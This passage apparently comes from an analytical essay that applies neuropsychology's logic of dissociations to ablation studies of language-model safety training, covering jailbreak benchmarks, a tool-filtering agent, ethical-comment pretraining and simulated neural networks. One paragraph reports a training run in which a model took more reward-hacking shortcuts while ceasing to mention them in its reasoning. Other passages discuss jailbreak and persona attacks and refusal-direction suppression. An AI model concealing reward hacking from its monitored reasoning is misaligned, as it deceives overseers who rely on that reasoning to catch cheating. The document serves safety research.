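AgentHarm, another benchmark in that study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang, Han and colleagues compared on all the main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, although it came second to last on a test of graduate-level science. The score doesn't show how much of that safety came from refusing and how much from incompetence. On a test like this, removing something that makes a model competent could make it look safer.

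Other benchmarks show almost no relation. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena Elo, a rating based on which models' answers people prefer. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), ten models answered questions in ten languages, and higher knowledge scores went with lower attack success rates (r = −0.47). Once the researchers subtracted the averages for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. The language averages also don't fit an explanation based on a single resource that the knowledge test measures. Models scored higher on that test in Spanish (87.7%) than in German (86.2%), but attacks also succeeded more often in Spanish (48.3% against 43.9%). Because the prompts differed between countries as well as languages, the study can't separate the effect of country from that of language.

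All of these are comparisons between finished models, which differ in both capability and the amount of safety training they received. A correlation near zero may mean only that those differences cancel out, so removing an ingredient from one recipe could still reduce general competence. But the results do give most reason to doubt inferences from bias and ethics scores, which could easily change because competence changed. A change in refusal is more likely to reflect a change in caution.

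### *SafeMCP*: the safety score that did not move

An ablation can also show the opposite pattern, in which usefulness falls and safety seems unaffected. In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a filter that hides dangerous tools from an AI agent before the agent chooses its next action. The filter first learned to predict what would happen after each tool call, then imitated 2,000 examples of safety reasoning, and finally went through reinforcement learning, with one reward for judging a situation correctly and another for removing the right tools.

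The reward for removing tools fell smoothly as the filter left in more dangerous tools or removed more harmless ones, with the worse of the two errors counting most. In one ablation, the researchers replaced this with an all-or-nothing reward, under which missing one dangerous tool was as bad as missing all of them. In another, they skipped reinforcement learning. They tested the filters with the same agent on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with benign ones, and on ToolEmu, where ordinary requests can lead to accidents.

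| Training of the filter | AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is safer) | AgentHarm, benign tasks (higher is better) | ToolEmu, safety (higher is better) | ToolEmu, usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| All-or-nothing reward for tools | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

The graded reward is part of the reinforcement learning stage, so it would be strange if it contributed only to usefulness while the whole stage contributed only to safety, as the AgentHarm results alone would suggest.

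The difference probably comes from what replaced the ingredient. Wang, Ren and colleagues believe that the all-or-nothing reward made the filter extremely cautious. When a filter gets worse at telling dangerous tools from harmless ones, either score can fall, depending on how its threshold for removing uncertain tools changes. If the threshold becomes stricter, the filter can block as much harm as before by also blocking more harmless work. If it becomes more lenient, the agent can stay just as useful while more harm gets through.

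The unchanged 0.19 therefore doesn't show that the graded reward contributed nothing to safety. To test whether it did, the researchers could adjust the threshold of the filter trained with the all-or-nothing reward until the agent scored 0.69 on benign tasks. If the harmful score then rose above 0.19, the graded reward had been helping with safety too.

On ToolEmu, replacing the graded reward lowered both scores instead of just one. Safety and usefulness each fell by 0.07, or about 10 of the 144 test cases. Skipping reinforcement learning also lowered both. The results fit the view that the graded reward made the filter better at telling tools apart, and that which score fell depended on the test and on how cautious the filter was.

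### When the measurement creates the difference

A dissociation can also arise because one of the tests has stopped measuring what it should. The preliminary results on ethical comments include an example from one of the five benchmarks on which Minder and colleagues measured attack success. This benchmark wraps harmful requests in persuasive arguments. The baseline and the model with comments throughout pretraining both had attack success rates of 0%, while the model with comments only in midtraining and the model trained on filtered text had rates of about 6%.

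A reader pointed out that the apparent advantage of adding comments from the start came mainly from this benchmark, and doubted that the 6% was more than noise. The baseline was already at 0%, so the benchmark could show harm from an ingredient but no benefit, which is called a floor effect. The researchers added error bars, some of which overlapped, and agreed that the tests were quite saturated.

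A few answers could change the average score substantially. A difference of 6 points on one of five benchmarks changes the average by 1.2 points, and the best model's average was only 1.7%. If that benchmark had 50 prompts, 6 points would be three harmful answers. If two equally safe models gave three harmful answers between them, all three would come from the same model about 24% of the time.

A score can also fall because the scoring program can't read the answers. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, rewarded language models for moral behaviour or moral reasoning in a repeated game, then tested whether instructions to adopt another persona could undo the training. One test required yes-or-no moral judgements. Under some of these instructions, the program couldn't read up to 82% of the answers from the morally trained 9-billion-parameter models, while models without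 moral training still gave readable answers. Counting the unreadable answers as mistakes would have suggested that moral training had destroyed the models' moral judgement under these instructions. Singh left those results out of the main claims.

In the larger, 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy without any attack fell from 78.0% to 66.5% after moral training. Nearly all of those answers were readable, so the model had changed its judgements. The same training made it much more resistant to the persona attacks in a separate set of scenarios. One shared resource can't explain both changes, because having more of a resource never lowers a score. Both might come from a greater readiness to call things wrong, or from two separate effects of training. A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored about 62% whatever its training, which Singh describes as a floor effect, so its results are weak evidence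 about whether moral training affects accuracy.

Training can change an indicator without improving the behaviour it is meant to track, as Google's account of an accidental penalty shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

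During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

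Someone who counted only the model's mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the penalty had greatly reduced cheating. Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This supports the conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in admissions. Researchers who ablate such a penalty therefore need a measure of shortcuts that doesn't depend on what the model writes about them.

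### Controls, and what they can't rule out

Researchers can apply Lashley's comparison between injuries of equal size to training by training one model without the ingredient and another without an equal amount of randomly chosen data. If the random removal damages safety just as much, the ingredient's contents aren't needed to explain the result. Researchers should repeat the random removal with several different selections, because any one of them may happen to contain something important.

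Singh used a similar control when adding an ingredient. Some models trained on the same persona attacks but received random rewards, matched to the moral-reasoning reward in range and frequency. The test covered 205 scenarios with five seeds and used a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores were less ethical. Attacks worsened the untrained model's score by 0.175 on average, but by only 0.030 after training with the moral-reasoning reward. Random rewards brought no significant improvement. Extra training and exposure to the attacks were therefore not enough to produce the improvement, but a consistent reward for something other than morality might also have helped. Singh notes that ruling this out would require another control.

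When researchers remove random data as a control, it must match the ingredient in whichever resource might explain the result, such as the number of examples or the amount of safety training. Only about 4% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples came from safety data sets, so removing that many examples at random would leave about 96% of the safety examples in place. This would control well for the number of examples but very poorly for the amount of safety training. To find out whether one safety data set has a distinct effect, researchers would have to compare removing it with removing an equal number of examples from the other safety data sets.

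Another remedy is to remove a quarter of the ingredient, then half, three quarters and all of it. In the example above, losing 20 units lowers knowledge accuracy by 0.3 points, losing 50 lowers it by 2.8, and losing 80 lowers it by 21. Removing more can therefore reveal a dependence that a small removal hides. But if the ingredient supplies only a small share of the resource, even removing all of it won't reach the steep part of the knowledge curve.

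Researchers can test whether a shared resource explains the result by varying that resource, for example by training models on 90%, 80% and 60% of the full dataset, and plotting each model's safety score against its capability score. If the model without the ingredient falls on the same curve as the models with less data, the loss of a shared resource is enough to explain its scores. If it is much less safe than a model on the curve with the same capability, that resource alone can't explain the difference.

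Such a plot is useful only if the capability test is sensitive enough. A test of 1,000 questions on which a model scores 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too large to detect a loss of 0.3 points. If the two models' answers were independent, detecting that loss reliably would take well over 100,000 questions. A harder test would work much better. If its accuracy were 80/(1 + e^((70 − R)/10)) per cent, lowering R by 20 units would reduce the score from 76.2% to 58.5%, and the apparent dissociation from the attack success rate would disappear.

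This is why psychologists try to match the difficulty of the tasks they compare. Researchers who train models can similarly remove training data at random and choose tests whose scores fall by about the same amount. But two tests that respond alike to fewer tokens may respond differently to poorer data. The tests should also share a scoring format. In Desai and colleagues' data, sharing a scoring format was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than being meant to measure the same thing. Scores on a free-text safety test graded by another model and a multiple-choice knowledge test could therefore diverge just because the formats differ.

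Floors and ceilings are easier to avoid. Wang, Han and colleagues first measured resistance to attack with a single role-play prompt, and 11 of 22 models refused every request. When they averaged over three prompts, no model had a perfect score, and the measure's correlation with AgentHarm safety, after adjusting for knowledge, rose from +0.50 to +0.72. When attack success rates are very low, researchers can also count an attack as successful if any of five answers is harmful, as Minder and colleagues did on most benchmarks in their full paper. A harder test may measure something slightly different, though, because a model that resists one attempt may not resist five.

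When some answers are unreadable, researchers can report the range of possible results. On a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, Wang, Han and colleagues found that the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. They calculated each model's score twice, once counting every invalid output as safe and once as a successful attack. If an ablation's effect has the same sign under the least favourable combination of these scores, the missing answers can't have produced it. With 82% of answers missing, the range will usually be too wide to support any conclusion.

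These controls require a lot of compute. Testing five doses, each with three random removals of the same size, takes 20 training runs. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 processor-hours for each run, so 20 runs would take 400,000, before repeating any with other seeds. Smaller models need less compute, but they may be on a different part of the curve. Each control also addresses only the resource that the researchers thought of. To rule out every explanation based on a single shared resource, researchers need to ablate a second ingredient and find a crossover, in which each of the two ablated models beats the other on one of the tests.

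## Double dissociations: when two ingredients affect different behaviours

Some double dissociations are not crossovers. Davies, drawing on Shallice, distinguishes two patterns that are easy to confuse, and only one of them avoids the problem of resource artifacts.

### Two patterns that look alike

Teuber's definition of a double dissociation requires a line between normal and impaired scores. Wherever psychologists draw it, a patient can score just above it on one task and just below it on the other. John Crawford and colleagues therefore proposed that the patient's two scores should also differ significantly from each other. Davies labels the resulting pattern DD1. It involves comparing each patient's two scores, whereas DD2 involves comparing the patients with each other.

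- DD1: patient A performs task I significantly better than task II, and patient B performs task II significantly better than task I.
- DD2: patient A performs task I significantly better than patient B does, and patient B performs task II significantly better than patient A does.

Suppose that A scores 90 on task I and 70 on task II, while B scores 10 and 30. Each does better on a different task, so the pair meets DD1. But A beats B on both tasks, so the pair fails DD2. A single resource can produce these scores. Let R be the amount a patient has left, out of 100 units:

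score on task I = 100 / (1 + e^((50 − R)/9.1))

score on task II = R

Suppose two patients differ only in how much damage they have suffered. The patient with 70 units left scores 90 on task I and 70 on task II, and the patient with 30 units left scores 10 and 30. Performance on task I falls only slightly with mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on task II declines steadily.

No pair of performance/resource curves can do the same for DD2, as long as neither score falls when the resource grows. Let f(R) and g(R) be the scores on tasks I and II, and let A have a units of the resource and B have b.

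- DD2 requires f(a) > f(b) and g(b) > g(a).
- If a were no larger than b, f(a) could not exceed f(b). So a is larger than b.
- But if a is larger than b, g(a) is at least as large as g(b), which contradicts g(b) > g(a).

HM and KF meet DD2 because HM was better at repeating digits and KF at learning word pairs. A pair can satisfy Teuber's original definition without meeting DD2. For example, if the normal range on task I starts at 70, a patient who scores 71 is normal and one who scores 69 is impaired, but the difference may be due to chance.

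DD2 also suits training experiments better, because it only compares two models on the same test and so needs no common scale. To apply DD1, a researcher has to decide whether a model does better on jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals) than on moral dilemmas, but an attack success rate of 12% isn't on the same scale as a misaligned choice rate of 50%. Psychologists solve this by checking how far the two scores usually differ in healthy people. The equivalent for language models would be a group of models trained on the full recipe with different seeds.

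### Traits that help on one test and hurt on another

The proof assumes that more of the resource never lowers a score. This is plausible for memory, but some traits of a language model improve one safety score and worsen another. Suppose two ablations produce models that differ only in how cautious they are. The more cautious model will resist more attacks and the other will answer more harmless requests, so each beats the other on one test. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, makes the general point that one module can produce a crossover if one measure rises with its output and the other falls.

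Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test that allows for this. They look for a reversed association, which is any relation between two scores that is not monotonic, meaning that it rises in some places and falls in others. Finding one takes at least three conditions. Suppose that models X, Y and Z resist 40%, 60% and 80% of attacks, and answer 60%, 80% and 50% of harmless requests. If caution alone determined both scores, the attack results would put the models in order of caution, and the share of harmless requests they answer would have to keep rising or keep falling along that order. Instead it rises and then falls, so the models must differ in something besides caution.

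A reversed association rules out a single process if each score moves in only one direction as the process gets stronger. It doesn't show that two processes can vary independently, and *Beyond Existence*, by Kadlec and van Rooij, gives a counterexample. Suppose two processes have strengths p₁ and p₂, one score is p₁ + p₂, and p₂ always equals −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and falls afterwards. If a second score rises with p₁ alone, the two scores show a reversed association even though p₁ completely determines p₂. A fixed number of training tokens could link two influences in a similar way, since adding ethics text would mean removing something else.

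### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

In their full paper on ethical comments, released in August 2026, Minder and colleagues varied when a model first sees the comments. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens from the same collection as Olmo 3. A classifier picked out documents that seemed harmful, and the researchers added an equal quantity of benign text. Another language model, prompted with a written constitution, then commented in the first person on each of these 51.4 million documents. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text. Each one follows a special marker that also opens the assistant's turn in the later chat training. The aim is for the model to learn a character with known values during pretraining, so that post-training can attach that character to the assistant.

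The researchers compared five recipes:

- the baseline, with no comments
- a filtered version, in which the model doesn't learn to predict the harmful documents
- an early version, with comments from the start of pretraining
- a late version, with comments only in midtraining
- a combined version, which repeats the early version's comments in midtraining

If we treat the combined version as the full recipe, the early comments and the late comments are two ingredients. The early model leaves out the late comments, and the late model leaves out the early ones. Both models learned from the same comments, and all five models then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

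The early and late models are not perfectly matched. The late stage took 72,895 steps, compared with about 25,000 for the normal cooldown it replaced, because the researchers gave each commented document its own sequence and filled the rest with padding. The late model therefore trained for about 19% more steps overall. It also learned the documents and the comments at different times, whereas the early model learned to predict both together. When the late model saw the documents again in midtraining, the researchers masked the loss on everything except the comments. This may matter, because in smaller models with early comments, masking the loss on the harmful documents removed most of the improvement on questions about the constitution. A late run that applied the loss to the documents as well would help separate the effects of timing and masking.

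The score on the AI-risk dilemmas is how often the model prefers the risky option, counting only dilemmas that have one. Another test has 678 scenarios, 217 of which form a hard subset. Each scenario offers four possible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. The researchers also ran every recipe at a smaller scale.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
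|---|---|---|
| AI-risk dilemmas | early ahead by about 4 points | early ahead by about 19 points |
| Constitution, hard questions | early ahead by about 7 points | early ahead by about 14 points |
| Jailbreaks | late equal or slightly ahead | late equal or slightly ahead |

Late comments had almost no effect on choices in the dilemmas, in contrast to what Tice and colleagues found when they inserted documents late. The early model's lead was largest for deception, gaming of metrics, power-seeking and privacy violations, but the baseline made the best choices in dilemmas about resisting human correction. Someone mainly worried about a model that resists correction would therefore draw a different lesson from this experiment than someone looking only at the average.

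The early comments also changed which values the models ranked highest. The early and combined models put truthfulness and justice first, while the other three put learning and creativity first, which the constitution doesn't mention. The early model's ranking agreed with the constitution on 75% of the pairs of values that the constitution seems to order, and the combined model's on 65%, compared with 28–32% for the other three. With only 16 values to rank, none of these figures differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance.

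The full paper also includes the planned control with neutral summaries. In the smaller models, summaries made jailbreaks slightly harder but left scores on the constitution test close to the baseline. General improvements in data quality could therefore explain part of the effect on jailbreaks, but not the effect on constitution following. The control can't settle the question for the dilemmas, because the comments themselves made little difference on them in the smaller models.

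### Does the late model win on jailbreaks?

DD2 requires the early model to do better on one test and the late model to do better on another. The 19-point lead on the dilemmas is too large for the choice of questions to explain. The test includes at least 586 dilemmas, so the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 3 points, and the lead is more than six times that.

The jailbreak result is much weaker. Minder and colleagues write in one place that the late model is more robust than the early one, and in another that the late model "matches or slightly exceeds" the early one. At the smaller scale, the average attack success rates of all five models were between 13.9% and 19.4%, so the early and late models differed by at most 5.5 percentage points. The gap hardly changed at the larger scale.

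The individual benchmarks also make differences between the models hard to detect. Averaged over the five recipes, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on two of the eight benchmarks, so those two can hardly separate the models. On the hardest, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, attacks succeeded for about 45% of 100 harmful behaviours, which gives a standard error of 5 points. Even after averaging over all eight benchmarks, this one alone adds about ±1.7 points of uncertainty to the difference between two models, if their results are independent.

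The ranking of the two models has also changed between reports. In a preliminary post about the smaller models, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reported that late comments made a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks than early ones did. Minder and colleagues later agreed that these results were too weak to rank the two methods, and their full paper reverses the ranking at both scales.

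The confidence intervals in the full paper don't include variation between training runs with different seeds. The five models at the larger scale also come from only three largely separate runs. The late model continued from a checkpoint of the baseline, and the combined model from a checkpoint of the early model, so each pair shared about nine tenths of its pretraining. The agreement between the early and combined models on the dilemmas is therefore not an independent replication. The 19-point lead is essentially the difference between one long run with comments and one without, though the filtered model, a separate run without comments, chose no better than the baseline. A second seed for the early recipe would be the most useful addition.

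The comparison between early and late comments therefore doesn't establish DD2. If the late model only equals the early one on jailbreaks, a single resource, such as the strength of the model's values, is enough to explain both results. The baseline might have little of it, the late model more and the early model the most. Resistance to jailbreaks might stop improving once values are as strong as the late model's, while choices in dilemmas might start to improve only when values are stronger than that.

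### A clearer crossover

Another experiment in the same paper provides a better candidate. Minder and colleagues varied the share of post-training conversations that began with a safety prompt, from 0% to 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. They kept the total at 300,000 conversations, so ordinary instructions replaced any safety examples they removed. Attack success fell sharply between 0% and 5%, and only modestly beyond that. The share had little effect on the dilemmas or the constitution test.

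These results make it possible to remove two quite different ingredients from the combined recipe, which normally has 10% safety examples:

- Without the safety examples, the model's attack success rate is much higher, but its choices in dilemmas are about as good as before.
- Without the early comments, the recipe becomes the late one. The attack success rate stays low, but the model chooses worse in dilemmas.

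Each of these two models clearly beats the other on one test, which meets DD2. The results also contain a reversed association, because the combined model with safety examples beats the baseline without them on both tests. So the pattern can't be explained by one shared resource, or by one trait, such as caution, that helps on one test and hurts on the other. This conclusion depends on one pretraining run per mixture, since the researchers repeated only the post-training.

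The page for the late model, dlab-spp's *mt-3b-instruct*, offers the weights for all five mixtures, so anyone can check the jailbreak half of this result without training a model. Running more attacks could reduce the uncertainty in the tests, but reducing the uncertainty between seeds would require new pretraining.

### What pretraining determines

Minder and colleagues conclude that "value alignment is determined by pretraining" because the early and combined models kept their lead on the dilemmas at every share of safety examples. But another of their experiments shows that the lead depends on post-training.

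The answers in their standard post-training data were written by the same model that wrote the pretraining comments, with the same constitution in its instructions. These answers discuss values in the first person and cite articles of the constitution. For comparison, the researchers kept the prompts but used the answers from the original data sets. The pretraining comments improved choices in dilemmas only when the post-training answers matched them. The researchers call this matching persona binding, because it attaches the character from pretraining to the assistant.

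Measurements before and after post-training lead to the same conclusion. At the end of pretraining, the early model picked the risky option 2.8 points less often than the baseline. After the matched post-training, the difference was 18.2 points. The questions had a different format before post-training, so the rates themselves aren't comparable across the two stages, but both models got the same format at each stage. The gap also widened on the constitution test, where the scores were 52.1% and 49.3% before post-training and 66.7% and 55.2% after it.

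The sweep of safety examples couldn't have revealed this dependence, because every mixture, including the one with no safety examples, consisted of answers written in the matching style. The researchers varied the prompts but not the answer style, which was the part of post-training that mattered. The sweep shows only that, given matched answers, the proportion of safety prompts has little effect on values and early comments have a large effect.

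In Minder and colleagues' experiments, switching to the matched answers improved choices in dilemmas for every recipe at the larger scale, including the baseline, which had never seen a comment. These results count against their further conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining", although the switch helped the early model more. They tested only supervised fine-tuning and describe whether the effect survives reinforcement learning as an open problem.

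There is good evidence, though, that some of what the assistant does comes from pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that called for that article. The baseline never cited it, while the early model cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. The early model could only have learned about the missing article from the pretraining comments. The experiment shows that a model can carry specific content from the comments into its behaviour as an assistant, but a model that cites an article may not act on it.

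What counts as a match is less clear. In the preliminary post, Minder and colleagues found that using the same marker for the assistant in pretraining and post-training was enough to recover most of the benefit against jailbreaks, and that the benefit disappeared with a different marker. In the full paper, the marker had only a small effect and the answers mattered much more, mainly for the dilemmas. These results may not conflict, since the model size, benchmarks and data all changed, but they make it hard to predict which post-training recipes would preserve the early advantage.

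Minder and colleagues then took the finished models and separately suppressed a direction linked to refusal and changed the conversation format learned in post-training. Either change made all the models vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the models trained on comments lost the most resistance. Scores on general capabilities changed by at most 3 points. The early and combined models still made the best choices in dilemmas, although suppressing the refusal direction narrowed the gap. Further training on chemistry lessons had a similar effect. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and all the models chose worse in dilemmas, but the early and combined ones still chose better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2%.

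The researchers infer that values lie "deeper" than refusals from their finding that refusals are more fragile under these disturbances. But a single dissociation like this could also appear if both behaviours relied on the same resource. The crossover in the safety-data sweep is better evidence that the two behaviours depend on different things.

### From a crossover to separate mechanisms

A double dissociation does not prove that safety examples build one mechanism in a model for refusing and early comments build another for values. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), the psychologist Chater described three ways such a conclusion can go wrong.

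A double dissociation can appear even when two tasks share nearly everything except a tiny specialised part each. Suppose one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another has the opposite allergy. The same system digests both foods, apart from some subtle chemistry, but someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer from these two people that each food has its own digestive system.

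This could easily be true of the language models. Both tests require a model to understand a situation and recognise what is wrong with one of the possible responses, but a jailbreak test scores the answer the model writes, while the dilemmas compare the probabilities of two given options. Safety examples may mostly teach the model to turn its recognition of harm into a refusal. Suppressing a single direction removed most of the resistance to jailbreaks, which fits a small specialised part better than a large separate system.

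Chater's next objection is that both parts may serve both tasks, but to different degrees. A javelin thrower and a shot-putter each get blisters from too much practice. The javelin thrower can still put the shot, and the shot-putter can still throw the javelin, because the two events press on different parts of the hand. Yet each athlete uses the whole hand, and almost the whole body, in both. Davies gives a more abstract version with two shared modules. Suppose that two parts of a model have strengths A and B, normally 100 each:

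resistance to jailbreaks = 0.8A + 0.2B

good choices in dilemmas = 0.2A + 0.8B

Halving A gives scores of 60 on the first task and 90 on the second, while halving B gives 90 and 60. This is a perfect crossover, even though A and B each contribute to both tasks.

The results of Minder and colleagues suggest something like this, because each ingredient affected both behaviours. Early comments mainly improved choices in dilemmas but also made jailbreaks harder. Late comments made jailbreaks harder too. Before post-training, they also lowered the combined model's rate of risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9%, but the late comments had little effect on that rate in a model without early comments.

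The remaining objection is that two tasks can dissociate because they have different backup strategies, even when they normally rely on the same parts. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the right hand and the legs equally. A person with an injured right hand can't write on the board but can pick fruit with the left, while a person with injured legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. The tasks dissociate only because the left hand can replace the right for picking fruit, and a chair can replace the legs for writing.

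For training experiments, this may be the most serious of the three. The standard recipe includes 30,000 safety examples that directly teach a model to handle harmful requests, but nothing like the dilemmas. Without the early comments, the safety examples can make up for the loss on jailbreaks, but nothing makes up for it on the dilemmas. The early comments might therefore matter equally to both behaviours in a recipe without the safety examples. The mixture with no safety examples partly tests this, and there too the models trained on comments resisted jailbreaks better than the baselines. A fuller test would also include similar dilemmas in post-training. If the late model then caught up with the early one, the early comments would be one of several ways to improve those choices, rather than the special source of the model's values.

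Chater concludes that double dissociation can't serve as a general principle for discovering the structure of the mind. But he thinks even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it, and that each case needs to be judged on its merits.

Davies replies to this kind of criticism that hardly anyone ever relied on such a principle. Teuber once called double dissociation "conclusive proof", but by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz was writing of its "logical insufficiency". Shallice himself pointed out that two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field show a double dissociation, although nobody would say that each part of the field has its own system. Davies notes that critics have published papers with titles such as *Why double dissociations don't mean much*, while nobody publishes such papers about reaction times. Like reaction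 times, a double dissociation only supports an inference to the best available explanation, and simulated neural networks have since added to the possible explanations.

On this account, what a double dissociation shows depends on which theories are competing. KF's case was important because it contradicted the leading model of memory. The crossover in the safety-data sweep similarly rules out the idea that training moves a model along a single scale from unsafe to safe, and that every safety test measures the model's position on that scale. The crossover doesn't favour separate mechanisms over shared parts that the two behaviours depend on unequally. Each ingredient affected both behaviours, which is some reason to prefer the shared-parts explanation.

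In *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, first published in 2012, the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that dissociations support conclusions about the mind better than the main alternative, which is to infer different mental processes from different patterns of activity in brain imaging. Chater had suggested that many of his objections to dissociations apply equally to imaging, because two tasks can produce peaks of activity in different places while relying on mostly the same processes. Machery's comparison doesn't answer those objections, since an inference can be better than its rival and still be weak. But it is relevant to anyone who would rather settle the question by looking inside a language model. Finding that jailbreaks and dilemmas activate different neurons would not show that the model needs those neurons for either task, whereas retraining it without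 the safety examples does show how their absence affects both behaviours.

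## Distributed representations: one ingredient, many mechanisms

Several behaviours of an artificial neural network often depend on the same parts to different degrees. These networks typically use distributed representations, in which each piece of information is spread across many units and each unit helps represent many pieces. Such a network can lose one ability and keep another without having a separate part for either.

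### Four units, two tasks

Suppose a network has four units and performs two tasks. On each task it adds up the units' contributions, and it succeeds if the total is at least 7.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task I | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Task II | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Without unit 1, the totals are 6 and 9, so the network fails task I and succeeds at task II. Without unit 4, the totals are 9 and 6, and the results are reversed. These results form a crossover, even though every unit contributes to both tasks. Someone who called unit 1 "the unit for task I" would overlook the other three, which supply 6 of the 10 points for that task. Units 2 and 3 would seem to do nothing, because the network still succeeds at both tasks if it loses only one of them.

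A larger version of this network has 100 copies of each unit, each contributing a hundredth as much. Removing a random quarter of its 400 units takes about 2.5 points off each task, give or take 0.1, so the network almost always still succeeds at both. In the small network, removing a random quarter means removing one unit, which produces a dissociation half the time. But if the damage removes all 100 copies of unit 1, the large network fails task I, as the small one did. Whether damage produces opposite deficits therefore depends on the size of the network and on whether the damage is concentrated on units with similar roles.

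### Farah and the locality assumption

In this example, the surviving units contribute as much as they did before. Neuropsychologists generally assume that damage to one part of the brain also leaves the other parts working as before. In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably wrong in general.

Suppose we change the four-unit network so that unit 2 gets half its input from unit 1. Removing unit 1 then also halves unit 2's contributions, so the total on task I falls by 5.5 points, although unit 1 itself supplied only 4.

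Farah's examples include patients who know much less about living things than about objects such as tools. The obvious explanation is that the brain stores knowledge about living things separately. Another is that it stores knowledge of what things look like separately from knowledge of what they do or are for, and that knowledge of living things depends more on the visual store. But some of these patients have also lost non-visual knowledge about living things, which damage to the visual store can't explain if locality holds.

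Farah and a colleague simulated this damage in a network whose visual and functional units were connected to each other. A living thing activated about 16 visual units and 2 functional ones on average, and a non-living thing about 9 and 7. Although the network had no separate store for living things, removing visual units impaired knowledge of them most. It also impaired functional knowledge about them, as losing such a store would, even though the functional units were intact. The few functional units for a living thing had settled into the right pattern partly through input from the many visual ones.

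Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, questioned how Farah's models violate the assumption. The surviving units work as before in the sense that each still turns its inputs into an output by the same rule. But their inputs have changed, so they no longer do the same job for the rest of the network. This change is enough to mislead anyone who infers the missing part's function directly from the deficit.

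### Plaut's network for reading

Farah's is one of several models that reproduce selective deficits in this way. *Commentary on Thomas* describes their general form as a single integrated and interactive system that handles all the items. In the best-known example, from 1995, the psychologist David Plaut simulated two patients with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can make someone read "forest" as "tree". CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones.

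The network Bullinaria describes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* learned to turn the letters of 40 words into patterns over 98 features of meaning, and those patterns into sounds. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and corrected patterns that were slightly wrong. Concrete words had more features than abstract words. Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, whose sparser patterns relied more on this direct route. Removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words, whose richer patterns relied more on those units. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, much as Chater's javelin thrower and shot-putter both use the whole hand.

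Plaut also found that random damage to either set of connections sometimes produced the opposite deficit. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) tested this in a simpler network with no layer between letters and meanings. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. Damage between letters and meanings usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more.

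Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results as double dissociations, because traditional reasoning needs only one patient of each kind. That standard is weak because when 100 networks are scattered around a small average difference, some will fall on the other side of zero by chance. The average difference between the two kinds of damage is more reliable. Training one model per ablation is like seeing only one of those 100 networks.

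### Bullinaria and Chater: what happens in larger networks

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks on a rule with exceptions. The network had to copy eight binary digits, but if the first four were all ones or all zeros, it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible inputs, 224 followed the rule and 32 were exceptions. The network had 16 hidden units (units between the input and the output), about twice as many as it needed. These are among the strongest dissociations they found in a typical network:

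| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Shrinking all connections equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Removing each of two connections on its own therefore produced a double dissociation. But Bullinaria and Chater didn't conclude that such results are common in brains. In a network this small, a few connections have so much influence that the network is not fully distributed. Even so, the crucial units and connections didn't perform any function for the dissociation to reveal.

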